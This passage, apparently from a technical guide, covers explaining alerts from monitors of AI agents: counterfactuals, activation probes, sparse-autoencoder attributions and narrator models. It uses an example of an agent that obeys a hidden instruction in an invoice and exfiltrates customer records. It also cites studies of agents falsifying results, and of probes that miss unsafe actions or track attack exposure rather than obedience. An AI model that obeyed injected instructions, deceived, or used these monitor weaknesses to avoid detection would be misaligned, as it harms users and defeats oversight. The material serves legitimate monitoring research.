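| 20 | Records alone | Changing the records |
| 40 | Records and addresses together | Changing either one |

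The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, but the advice to a reviewer is different each time.

These definitions name measurements but give no values for them. A counterfactual gives values by describing a specific session that would not have raised the alert. With the same calls and running time, a session with 40 record reads and 2 outside addresses would have scored exactly 10, and one with 48 reads and 1 address would have scored 9.84. An agent held to either pair of limits could still be obeying the hidden instruction, so preventing the alert would not necessarily fix the fault.

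Sufficient reasons are also more useful when stated as ranges. "Exactly 80 record reads" is too narrow, because 52 or more would trigger the alert whatever else happened. Three or more outside addresses would also trigger it regardless of anything else. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) extends both kinds of explanation from exact values to sets of values and shows that the rule linking them still holds.

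### Exact answers for learned models

For a learned model, a program can find a contrastive explanation by starting with all the features and removing them one at a time. At each step, a solver either finds values of the remaining features that change the model's output or proves that there are none. If it finds such values, the feature stays out.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this approach on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using boosted trees and small neural networks. Contrastive explanations averaged about two features, compared with 9 for sufficient reasons in the trees and 20 in the networks. Computing them took 0.8 seconds on average for the trees and less than 0.1 seconds for the networks. Their short length is convenient for an alert, and each comes with a proof that the change works.

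The proof applies to only one alternative input, so the paper adds a stronger kind of explanation that also lists which other features must stay the same. Under these explanations, 58 percent of the features in the trees could take any value without affecting the new prediction, but only 17 percent in the networks could. Likewise, in the invoice example, twenty records and one address prevent an alert only while tool calls and running time remain fairly ordinary.

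All the models in these experiments were classifiers, and the largest network had 1,121 parameters. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) still listed neural networks among the models for which exact explanations scaled poorly. Isolation forests are also made of trees, so exact answers seem feasible for them. For a large autoencoder, a developer will probably have to use a search that can't prove its answer is exact.

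### Searching for a nearby normal session

A good counterfactual should fall below the threshold, change the session little, change few measurements, and describe something that could really happen. The usual search covers the first two of these aims by minimizing

cost(x′) + λ × d(x, x′)

Here x is the flagged session and x′ is the candidate. One term of the sum falls as the detector rates x′ as more normal. The other is the distance d between the two sessions, weighted by λ. If the detector is a neural network, the program can use the gradient of the sum to adjust x′ slightly at each step.

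Small changes and few changes are different aims. The small autoencoder from the previous section gave a session of 36 calls in six minutes a score of 18, because its score was half the squared gap between the two standardized values. If its threshold is 2, all three of these sessions just avoid an alert:

| Alternative session | Standardized values | Measurements changed | Distance from (6, 0) |
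|---|---|---|---|
| 28 calls in 10 minutes | (4, 2) | 2 | 2.8 |
| 20 calls in 6 minutes | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| 36 calls in 14 minutes | (6, 4) | 1 | 4 |

A search that minimizes straight-line distance would return the session of 28 calls in 10 minutes, which changes both measurements even though changing either one alone would be enough. With dozens of measurements, such a search may change nearly all of them slightly, leaving the reviewer unable to tell which ones to examine.

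Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, addressed this by first selecting the signals whose reconstruction error stays high for more than 90 percent of the flagged time window. Their system then runs the gradient search on those signals only, for up to 75,000 steps, and leaves the others unchanged. They compared this method with a search over all signals and with presenting the autoencoder's reconstruction as the normal version. They used two datasets, one from a water-pump test rig with 8 signals and one from a truck with 11.

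| Data | Method | Validity | Share of signals changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.246 |
| Pump | Search over all signals | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.214 |
| Pump | Search over selected signals | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.150 |
| Truck | Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.140 |
| Truck | Search over all signals | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.200 |
| Truck | Search over selected signals | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.156 |

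Validity is the share of counterfactuals that the detector accepts as normal. Feature selection reduced the changes to one or two signals on average, which makes the explanations much easier to read. It did not lower validity on the truck data, but on the pump data a third of the counterfactuals would still have raised an alert. A system that uses this method should therefore run each counterfactual through the detector before showing it to anyone.

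Some of these failures may follow from the rule about sufficient reasons. If the selector leaves out every signal in a sufficient reason, no change to the selected signals can succeed. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the search over all signals also failed in 28 percent of cases, even though the reconstruction shows that a normal version always existed. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest the choice of parameters, the limit on search steps and the quality of the feature selection as possible causes.

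The paper's counts also show that a valid counterfactual gives little evidence about whether the alert was justified. On the pump data, the search succeeded for 68 percent of true alerts and 68 percent of false ones. A counterfactual describes the detector's boundary, which exists whether or not the machine is faulty.

In the truck example, two signals normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.99, but one of them had gone flat. The counterfactual replaced the flat line with a curve that followed the other signal. Across anomalies of this type, counterfactuals restored the correlation to 0.93. Someone who knows the truck could conclude from the counterfactual that the sensor was broken.

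Running thousands of steps for every alert may be too slow for a monitor that handles many alerts. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) trains a network to produce the counterfactual directly, so each new case takes a single pass. The paper tests this method on classifiers, using 13 datasets, but not on anomaly detectors.

A complex detector may give low anomaly scores to inputs that make no sense, so repairs need a separate safeguard to keep them realistic. *AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) generates the repaired version with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data step by step. The method trains this model on normal examples only and guides each step towards four properties: the total anomaly score falls, the score of the abnormal-looking part falls, the rest of the input stays similar, and the score of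 the rest rises by no more than a set tolerance. In the paper's tests on factory images and industrial sensor data, the guided model met these criteria better than an ordinary diffusion model.

The four properties do not require the score to fall below the threshold. Returning only the customer records to normal would satisfy all four, because it lowers the invoice score from 54 to 18 and changes nothing else. The method lowers the score as far as it can, but a session presented as normal should have to score below the detector's threshold.

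### Edits that restore a normal pattern

A counterfactual can also be an edit to a familiar pattern. In *PUPAE*, Der, Yeh and colleagues (2024) noticed that engineers, doctors and scientists often describe anomalies as "like A, except for B", where A is normal and B is a corruption. The PUPAE method fills in this template for time series, such as hourly electricity demand. One of its outputs describes a stretch of demand as like 23 January 2013, except for a spike at 4:30 in the morning.

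PUPAE takes the flagged stretch, finds the most similar stretch of normal data, and tries a fixed list of edits. It can stretch or shrink the series by up to 20 percent, ignore a short section, correct the timing of individual peaks, smooth out noise, remove a trend, correct a sudden change of level, or flip the series left to right or upside down. For each edit it calculates

improvement = distance after the edit / distance before the edit

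and reports the edit with the lowest ratio. Some edits carry penalties, since otherwise the program could match almost anything by ignoring most of the data.

To test PUPAE, the researchers inserted one of eight kinds of anomaly into each of 9,600 series. A separate detector found 7,831 of the anomalies, and PUPAE identified the right kind for 84 percent of those. Its accuracy was 100 percent for left-to-right flips, changes of speed and noise, but 57 percent for changes of level and 44 percent for distorted timing, which it often labeled as a change of speed. Most of the inserted types correspond directly to an edit on PUPAE's list, so it could perform worse on unfamiliar anomalies.

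This format would suit automated workers that follow a schedule. A software robot's alert might read, "Tuesday's run was like Monday's, except that every step took 9 percent longer." Anyone who maintains the robot would suspect a slow server. Naming the normal day that the run resembles also helps, because resembling a public holiday means something different from resembling an ordinary Monday.

PUPAE works independently of the detector. Its edit shows what would make the data resemble normal data by PUPAE's own measure of distance, so a detector that uses another measure may still flag the edited version. PUPAE also allows only one edit per explanation, because Der and colleagues found anomalies with several causes to be very rare in standard benchmarks. For agents, one edit may not be enough even when there is only one cause. In the invoice session, the hidden instruction affected two measurements,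 and correcting only one of them would not have stopped the alert.

Another shortcut is to ask a language model the "what if" question in words. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a video model which anomalies would occur without a named element of the scene. For a video of an earthquake, the model's normal explanation reported a car accident. When asked about the scene without the earthquake, the model described an ordinary street. The anomaly score stayed below 0.2 throughout under both prompts, so the change in the text did not reflect a change in what the detector registered.

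### When a true reason gives the wrong advice

The rule about sufficient reasons predicts that an explanation can give a true reason, and a person can act on it correctly, without changing the outcome. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measures how often this happens when language models explain decisions made by rule systems. The study is a single-author preprint, and its main experiments use exact rules, not learned scores.

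Its opening example is a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact bars admission. A language model correctly explains that the assets exceed the limit and cites the right regulation. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, it is refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity, where recourse means something a person can do to get a different decision. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites, with the request itself unchanged, can reverse the decision. In symbols, let D be the decision, x the facts of the case, and Δ the cited facts that the person may change without asking for something else. Then

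the explanation is recourse-valid if D(y) = allow for some y that differs from x only in Δ

The study's main proposition is that this holds exactly when Δ includes at least one fact, other than those that define the request, from every sufficient reason for the denial. Arunkumar presents this as a known result applied to a new setting. So if the reasons have no facts in common, an explanation that gives only one of them always fails, but if they all share a fact, an explanation that gives any one reason is enough.

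Holding the request fixed can greatly change the result. In one of the rule systems, a violation can occur only if the request is not an update to something that already exists. Changing the request to an update would avoid every violation, but the person would then be asking for something else. Similarly, an invoice agent that processed no invoices might avoid alerts, but it would be of no use to the office.

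The study covers seven rule systems. Two come from Cedar, a language for access rules, and two from Gatekeeper, which accepts or rejects software submitted to run on a computing cluster. The other three encode US eligibility rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven systems, no single reason was enough in 95 to 100 percent of the denials that had two or more reasons. In the seventh, any single reason was enough because all the reasons shared a fact about the user's role.

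Arunkumar drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with one reason from each system, 420 cases in total. Twenty language models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 141,750 explanations. Another model extracted the facts that each explanation cited, and a program checked exactly whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. The author also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict as the model's extractions 95 percent of the time.

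Arunkumar's central result is how well citing a true reason predicts recourse, measured by AUROC (also called ROC-AUC), where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUROC was 0.93 for the small open models on denials with one reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models on denials with several. The proposition leads us to expect this, because a true reason covers everything when it is the only one but leaves the others in force when there are several.

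Stricter checks of correctness did no better. Of the explanations of these denials that gave at least one complete and true reason, 37 percent would still have left the person refused. The number of facts cited was a better predictor (AUROC 0.75), because an explanation that cites more facts is more likely to include one from every reason.

Stronger models did much better, but all of them became less reliable as the reasons multiplied. The table shows the share of explanations with recourse validity:

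| Reasons for the denial | Small open models | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models | Facts in the smallest working change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 4.5 |

The last row rests on only 34 cases. Even so, the fall is steep and occurs in every group of models.

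Arunkumar also tested whether a language model could replace the exact program as a judge. Three judges rated explanations from 1 to 5 on several questions. When asked whether the reasons were true, they gave 84 to 89 percent of explanations a 4 or 5, and their ratings barely separated explanations that gave recourse from those that did not (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). The judges did better when asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons. On this question, AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. An operator who uses such a judge should therefore ask about the outcome, and should first test the judge on cases with known answers.

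A smaller experiment in the study comes closer to automated workers. It uses a synthetic gateway with eight rules for blocking an agent's tool calls. In the main comparison of six models, 75 to 99 percent of explanations gave a complete valid reason, but only 49 to 78 percent of those that cited any facts were recourse-valid. When the prompt said that rule order did not matter and asked for every rule that applied, the recourse-valid share rose to between 90 and nearly 100 percent for the five open models among the six. Recourse is easier on this gateway than in most of the other systems because its reasons share facts.

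### Better prompts and working advice

Arunkumar tried several remedies on denials with several reasons. The results for the three small models that received every version of the prompt show the pattern:

| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note for the audit log | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Say exactly what would need to change | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Explain to the requester, at any length | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
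| Name every rule that causes the denial | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Model receives the smallest working change | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Model receives every sufficient reason | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Simply asking what would need to change did not help, presumably because a model that misses a reason also leaves it out of its advice. Addressing the requester helped mainly because it allowed longer answers, and most of the gain disappeared when the limit of two to four sentences stayed in place.

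Asking for every rule is the easiest effective remedy. It raised scores by 0.14 to 0.61 in all 14 open models that had room to improve, although their explanations became longer and cited more irrelevant facts. Reasoning helped further. Two models that used both scored 0.97 to 0.98 overall, and 0.84 to 0.90 on denials with four or more reasons.

All three models did best when given a computed list of all the reasons. For anomaly alerts, this suggests that a program should work out the reasons from the detector and leave only the wording to the language model.

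Recourse validity is a lenient standard because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would have kept the alert from firing. For the invoice session, the explanation "The number of records and addresses was unusual" passes even though a reader could respond by allowing 60 records, which would trigger the alert again. Arunkumar therefore also extracted the specific changes that explanations proposed and ran the decision rules on them.

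The advice worked much less often than one would expect from recourse validity. When the prompt asked what would need to change, 81 to 86 percent of explanations from the three small models proposed a usable change, but it reversed the decision for only 17 to 21 percent. Advice worked 59 to 64 percent of the time when the explanation had recourse validity and at most 2 percent of the time when it didn't. Even when the models received the smallest working change, their advice worked in only 30 to 69 percent of cases. Nobody checked by hand that the proposed changes were extracted correctly, so the exact figures are less certain than the main results. An alert system can avoid sending advice that doesn't work by running the proposed values through the detector first.

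### Carrying the argument over to a learned score

The proposition applies to any function that gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, such as "the score exceeds 10", even if the decision doesn't come from written rules. The invoice session is an example of the proposition, since an explanation that mentions only the 80 record reads is true but has no recourse validity. The argument does not apply directly to a language-model monitor whose verdict varies between runs. It also assumes that the detector stays the same, so advice based on last week's normal profile may fail after an update.

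The explanation must also cite the detector's own inputs, and "it obeyed a hidden instruction" doesn't cite any. Removing the instruction would probably have prevented the alert by changing what the agent did, but someone would have to run the agent again to find out, because this can't be calculated from the detector.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs can vary separately. As with Shapley values, it can include combinations that never occur in real work, where two measurements that look like independent reasons for the alert may always change together. Limiting the calculation to realistic sessions would help, but the developer would then have to decide which sessions are realistic.

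Someone must also be able to find all the sufficient reasons. This is easy for the invoice formula and feasible for the trees and small networks described above. For a larger network, a search can find a change that works, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

Even if all these conditions hold, the failure may be more or less common than in Arunkumar's rule systems. Eligibility rules often deny a request independently, whereas a learned score may exceed its threshold only because several moderate deviations add up. Changing any one of them could then be enough to prevent the alert, as in the invoice example with a threshold of 40. Operators can measure how common the failure is by rerunning the detector on their own past alerts, changing one measurement at a time over its normal range. If most alerts still fire whichever measurement is changed, explanations that name only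 the main cause will regularly mislead the people who act on them.

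## Explaining alerts that come from a model's internal activations

A probe may be able to detect the hidden instruction itself, which the invoice monitor's four totals did not capture. When the agent's language model reads the invoice, each of its layers produces an activation, a long list of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word). If hidden instructions change these numbers in a consistent way, the probe can raise an alert before the agent opens any customer records. The numbers have no labels, so a reviewer could not interpret an alert that listed them.

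### How a probe works as a monitor

The simplest probe is linear:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. To train the probe, a developer runs labeled examples through the language model, records the activations at one layer, and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two classes, without changing the language model. For command-line agents, *Agent MechSuits* (2026) labels individual steps. It labels all steps of benign tasks and refusals in malicious tasks as harmless, and the critical steps that carry out a malicious task as harmful.

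A session can have thousands of tokens, so the developer must also decide how to combine their scores. The probe can take the average, the maximum, or, if it is an attention probe, a weighted average with learned weights.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to recognize conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the tests used six outside datasets, including medical notes and tool calls. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language-model monitors. The probes needed about a millionth of the compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. With the false-alarm rate set at 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 percent for the best language-model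 monitor.

At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes came close to the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost, and the work informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini products. The main difficulty was long prompts, which the probes in this table did not encounter in training:

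| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging dilutes the signal, as it did for the outlier detectors in Advani's test. If ten tokens in a 100,000-token prompt score 8 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.0008. Kramár and colleagues also tried sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8 percent of prompts with the least certain probe scores. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide.

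Both studies monitored users' requests, not agents' actions. When probes monitor agents, they can have a high AUROC and still catch little at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs at 2 percent false alarms per turn, but only 18.9 percent at 1 percent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter hostile instructions in tool results. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold meant for 5 percent false alarms. Gao treats the test as too small because the study's plan required 40 unsafe cases.

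False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a probe has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, ten checks give about a 40 percent chance of at least one. Operators should therefore set the threshold based on the rate of false alarms per task, and reviewers need explanations that help them recognize a false alarm.

*AgentDecept* replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. An operator without access to the worker's internals could do the same. But these activations reflect how the second model processes the transcript, so an explanation based on them cannot reveal more about the worker's internal state than the transcript implies.

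### Where in the transcript the probe fired

If a probe averages token scores, each token contributes its score divided by the number of tokens. If the probe instead uses the highest-scoring ten-token window, that window alone determines the score, and the alert can quote it.

An attention probe takes more care, because each token has both a value and a weight. McKenzie and colleagues plotted the two separately. In one request, "money" and "launder" were high on both, and the probe classified it as high-stakes. In another, "jammer" had a high value, but most of the weight fell on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the request as low-stakes. With made-up numbers, the second case looks like this:

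| Token | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| jammer | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| research | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| purposes | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

A display of the values alone would highlight "jammer", although "research" affected the score more. An alert should therefore highlight tokens by their contributions.

Even correct contributions can direct a reviewer to the wrong passage, because they highlight the tokens where the probe responded, which may not include the text that caused the response. In a language model, the activation at each token depends on the text before it, so a probe may fire at a tool call because of an instruction thousands of tokens earlier. Deleting a passage and running the probe again can help to find the cause.

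McKenzie and colleagues traced a probe's high-stakes rating of a message to a single word. The message came from someone who had used emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and wondered whether that was wrong. Without the word "emergency", the rating changed to low-stakes. A reviewer given this explanation could close the case in seconds.

### Probes that track something else

A probe meant to detect high stakes can instead learn to detect something that often accompanies them, such as the word "emergency". The developer's name for the probe will then misdescribe what it detected in every alert.

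*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes exposure, meaning that an agent has read a hostile instruction, from commitment, meaning that it goes on to obey. On AgentDojo tasks with a Qwen model, the agent obeyed in 141 attacked sessions and did not in 99, and another 40 sessions contained no attack. Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, to distinguish the sessions where the agent obeyed from all the others. The probe separated attacked sessions from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, even when the agent had not obeyed. But its AUROC for predicting whether an attacked agent would obey, before it acted, was only 0.67.

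An alert from this probe would be unfaithful if it read "The agent is about to take an unsafe action." The wording "The agent has read something that resembles a hostile instruction" would be closer to what the probe detects. Token scores might not reveal the mistake, because they could highlight the same instruction for either wording.

Retraining on attacked sessions alone raised the AUROC for obedience to 0.76 for the same type of probe and 0.85 for a logistic one. Results also varied between models. With the usual training, a probe on Mistral-7B predicted obedience but tended to rank attacked sessions below clean ones, while a probe on OLMo-2-7B learned to detect both attacks and obedience. A developer therefore can't assume that the same training will produce the same monitor on a new model.

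*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. A probe separated sessions with a visible injected instruction from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998, but its AUC against a scrambled control was 0.489, about chance. The probe evidently responded to something the real and scrambled versions shared rather than to the instruction's meaning.

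A simpler monitor may sometimes be enough. In Sinha's test, a classifier based on the words and word pairs in the visible text matched the logistic probe, with an AUROC of 0.855. When the training and test data shared no user tasks, the classifier scored 0.78 and the probe 0.80. The text classifier gives each word its own weight, so its alerts are much easier to explain.

### Splitting the score over named features

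A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ its direction, and e the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, then h is the sum of all the fᵢdᵢ plus e. Putting this into the probe's formula gives

score = Σ fᵢ × (w · dᵢ) + residual

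Each feature contributes its strength times its alignment with the probe. The residual is w · e plus any constants. The features start unnamed, so a person or a language model labels each one after reading the texts that activate it most.

Suppose a probe on the invoice agent has a threshold of 2.5 and gives this result:

| Feature label | Strength | Alignment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions inside a document | 7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
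| Sending data to outside addresses | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Routine bookkeeping | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Residual | | | 0.9 |
| Total | | | 3.1 |

The named features add up to 2.2, which is below the threshold, so the alert would not have fired without the unexplained residual. It also would not have fired without the first feature, because the score would have been 1.0. An alert that mentioned only instructions inside a document would give a true reason but omit an equally necessary part of the score. The alert should list the residual on its own line and include a warning whenever the named features don't reach the threshold by themselves.

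Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) split a probe on Gemma-2-9B over a dictionary of 16,384 features. The normalized reconstruction error was 0.21, so the dictionary missed roughly a fifth of the variation in the activations. The missing share of a probe's score can be larger or smaller than that, depending on how the reconstruction error e aligns with the probe's weights w, but an operator can calculate it exactly for each alert.

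The rows can be wrong even when the residual is small. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that if the strengths are wrong, the attribution is wrong too, even if the reconstruction is accurate. These errors are largest when features are correlated or form a hierarchy. With such an error, the total would still be 3.1, but some of the 2.1 might belong to a different feature.

Labels can also be too broad. A feature labeled "instructions inside a document" might respond to attacks, payment terms and recipes, but a reviewer would naturally think of an attack. The evidence for this problem is indirect. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work by Ma and colleagues, in which features selected for their connection with reasoning often reflected particular words instead. To guard against this, an alert could show the feature's label alongside a few ordinary passages that strongly activate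 the feature.

Tiwari and colleagues' main experiment compared the features a probe reads with those the model uses. They instructed Gemma to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and applied a probe for truth. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features on each list, and 22 of the top 200, were on both. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer in 13 to 27 percent of cases, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed it in 6 percent, and removing random features changed it in 1 percent. So the features that explain an alert may have had little effect on what the worker did.

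Part of this gap came from ranking features by alignment alone, which ignores whether a feature is active. Sixteen features chosen by both alignment and activation strength changed the answer in 17.6 percent of cases, compared with 6.1 percent for the 16 best-aligned features. They also had more than twice the effect on the probe's score. Alerts should therefore rank features by contribution, as in the invoice example.

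The list of features can also depend on an arbitrary training choice. Tiwari and colleagues trained a logistic probe with several strengths of penalty on large weights. All versions had a training accuracy of at least 98 percent, but the two most different ones shared only about 4 of their top 30 features. Each list could accurately describe its own probe, but the difference between them is a good reason not to treat either as a discovery about the agent.

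*GateWatch* (2026) instead builds the monitor from readable rules over such features. A rule leaves no unexplained residual, because the verdict depends only on the features it names, but the rule is only as clear as the labels on those features. In the paper's example, the best ordinary probe is more accurate but has no readable rule.

### Describing activations in words

A second language model can also describe activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. They used about a million training examples with known answers, which covered the model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and the words just before or after the activations. The developer inserts the activations into the prompt at placeholder positions and adds a question in ordinary language. An operator might ask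 about an agent, "Is it following an instruction from a document?"

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on facts that did not appear in the text. In one test, they used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the prompt gave only a name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for untrained copies of those models. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent correctly.

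These correct answers are good evidence that oracles can extract information from activations. But most answers were wrong, and the oracles often guess without expressing doubt. An alert that included such a guess would need to label it as a guess.

When the facts do appear in the text, an oracle may reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that reconstruction. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what a model could learn from the input text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves oracle training but still describes this problem as an obstacle to evaluation.

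In the invoice case, a description such as "A document asks for customer records" would be correct even if the oracle had inferred it from reconstructed text. The description would not show that the request triggered the probe or that the agent intended to comply. A reviewer could learn as much by giving the invoice to an ordinary language model.

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Researchers at Anthropic developed a method without this requirement, the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, measured by

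variance explained = 1 − (rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activation)

The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after a first stage of training on text summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished versions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyme, the description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated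 into English but the answers had not.

They also found false claims in the descriptions. For a text about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

Accurately rebuilding an activation from its description is weak evidence that each claim in the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument. Across 40 conversations, a scoring model rated the true description higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. It did so in only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons with fluent versions of the true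 description that had one, two or four falsified claims.

Newer training methods reduce the problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the system to model the range of activations that fit a description, which slows the growth of false claims during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, and they tested whether descriptions could reveal that a model had silently made something up. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training.

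Sinha's study tested such descriptions on agents. A classifier that used only the descriptions had an AUROC of 0.57 for predicting which attacked agents would obey, while the logistic probe on the activations reached 0.85. The descriptions apparently lost most of the information that the probe used. This is understandable, because a description covers the whole activation, whereas a linear probe uses a single direction in it.

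An operator can check for this loss by running the probe on the rebuilt activation. If the score falls below the threshold, the description leaves out too much of what triggered the alert, and the operator should not give it to a reviewer as the reason. If the score stays above it, the description contains enough information to trigger the alert, but its individual claims may still be false.

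## Turning a flagged log into a written explanation

Attributions and counterfactuals still have to be turned into sentences a busy reviewer can read, and operators increasingly use a language model to do this. A narrator is a language model that explains an alert raised by another system. Some narrators receive the detector's attributions, while others receive only the worker's log and the fact that an alert fired. A language-model monitor needs no narrator because it gives its verdict and reasons together. Explanations from these three arrangements can look very similar, but they differ in what they can be faithful to.

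### One alert in three versions

A narrator that received the detector's attributions for the invoice session might write:

> The session scored 54, and alerts start at 10. The agent read 80 customer records instead of the usual 20, which added 36 points. It contacted three outside addresses instead of the usual one, which added 16.

A reviewer can check every number in this text against the detector's output, but nothing in it points to the hidden instruction.

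A narrator that received the log, including the text of the invoice, might write:

> The agent opened an invoice that contained instructions for AI systems. It then read 80 customer records and sent data to three outside addresses. This looks like an attack through a document.

This account of the event is correct and more useful to someone looking for the cause, but it does not faithfully explain the alert. Although the 80 records match one of the detector's four totals, the narrator had no information about what the detector measured and could just as easily have picked out an odd file name.

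A language-model monitor that read the same log might write:

> Abnormal. An invoice told the agent to collect customer records. The agent obeyed, read 80 records and sent them to three outside addresses.

The wording is almost the same as the log narrator's. But here the model's own verdict triggered the alert, so the hidden instruction may be the actual reason for the alert.

| Who writes the text | What the writer receives | What the text can be faithful to |
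|---|---|---|
| Narrator with attributions | The score and each measurement's share | The detector, if the attributions are faithful |
| Narrator with the log | The log and the fact of the alert | Its own reading of the log |
| Language-model monitor | The log | Its own verdict |

Since readers can't tell these arrangements apart from the wording, an alert should state which one produced its text.

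### A narrator that receives attributions

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that finds money mules, customers whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. The same steps could also explain alerts about an agent's sessions.

The detector is a LightGBM model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It uses 280 features of each customer, such as the number of people who sent them money in the last 180 days, to estimate the probability that the customer is a mule. A version of SHAP for tree models then divides the prediction exactly among the features. SHAP works with the logarithm of the odds here, so a SHAP value of 0.34 multiplies the odds by e^0.34, or about 1.4.

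The system keeps the ten features with the largest absolute SHAP values. For each one, the narrator receives the feature's name and meaning, the customer's value, the SHAP value and its direction, and the median and 90th percentile for comparison. The prompt instructs the narrator to cite only these features, not to speculate, and to follow a fixed format that lists the supporting features for each red flag. Experts at the bank periodically rate the narratives, which can reveal recurring mistakes but won't stop every faulty narrative from reaching an analyst.

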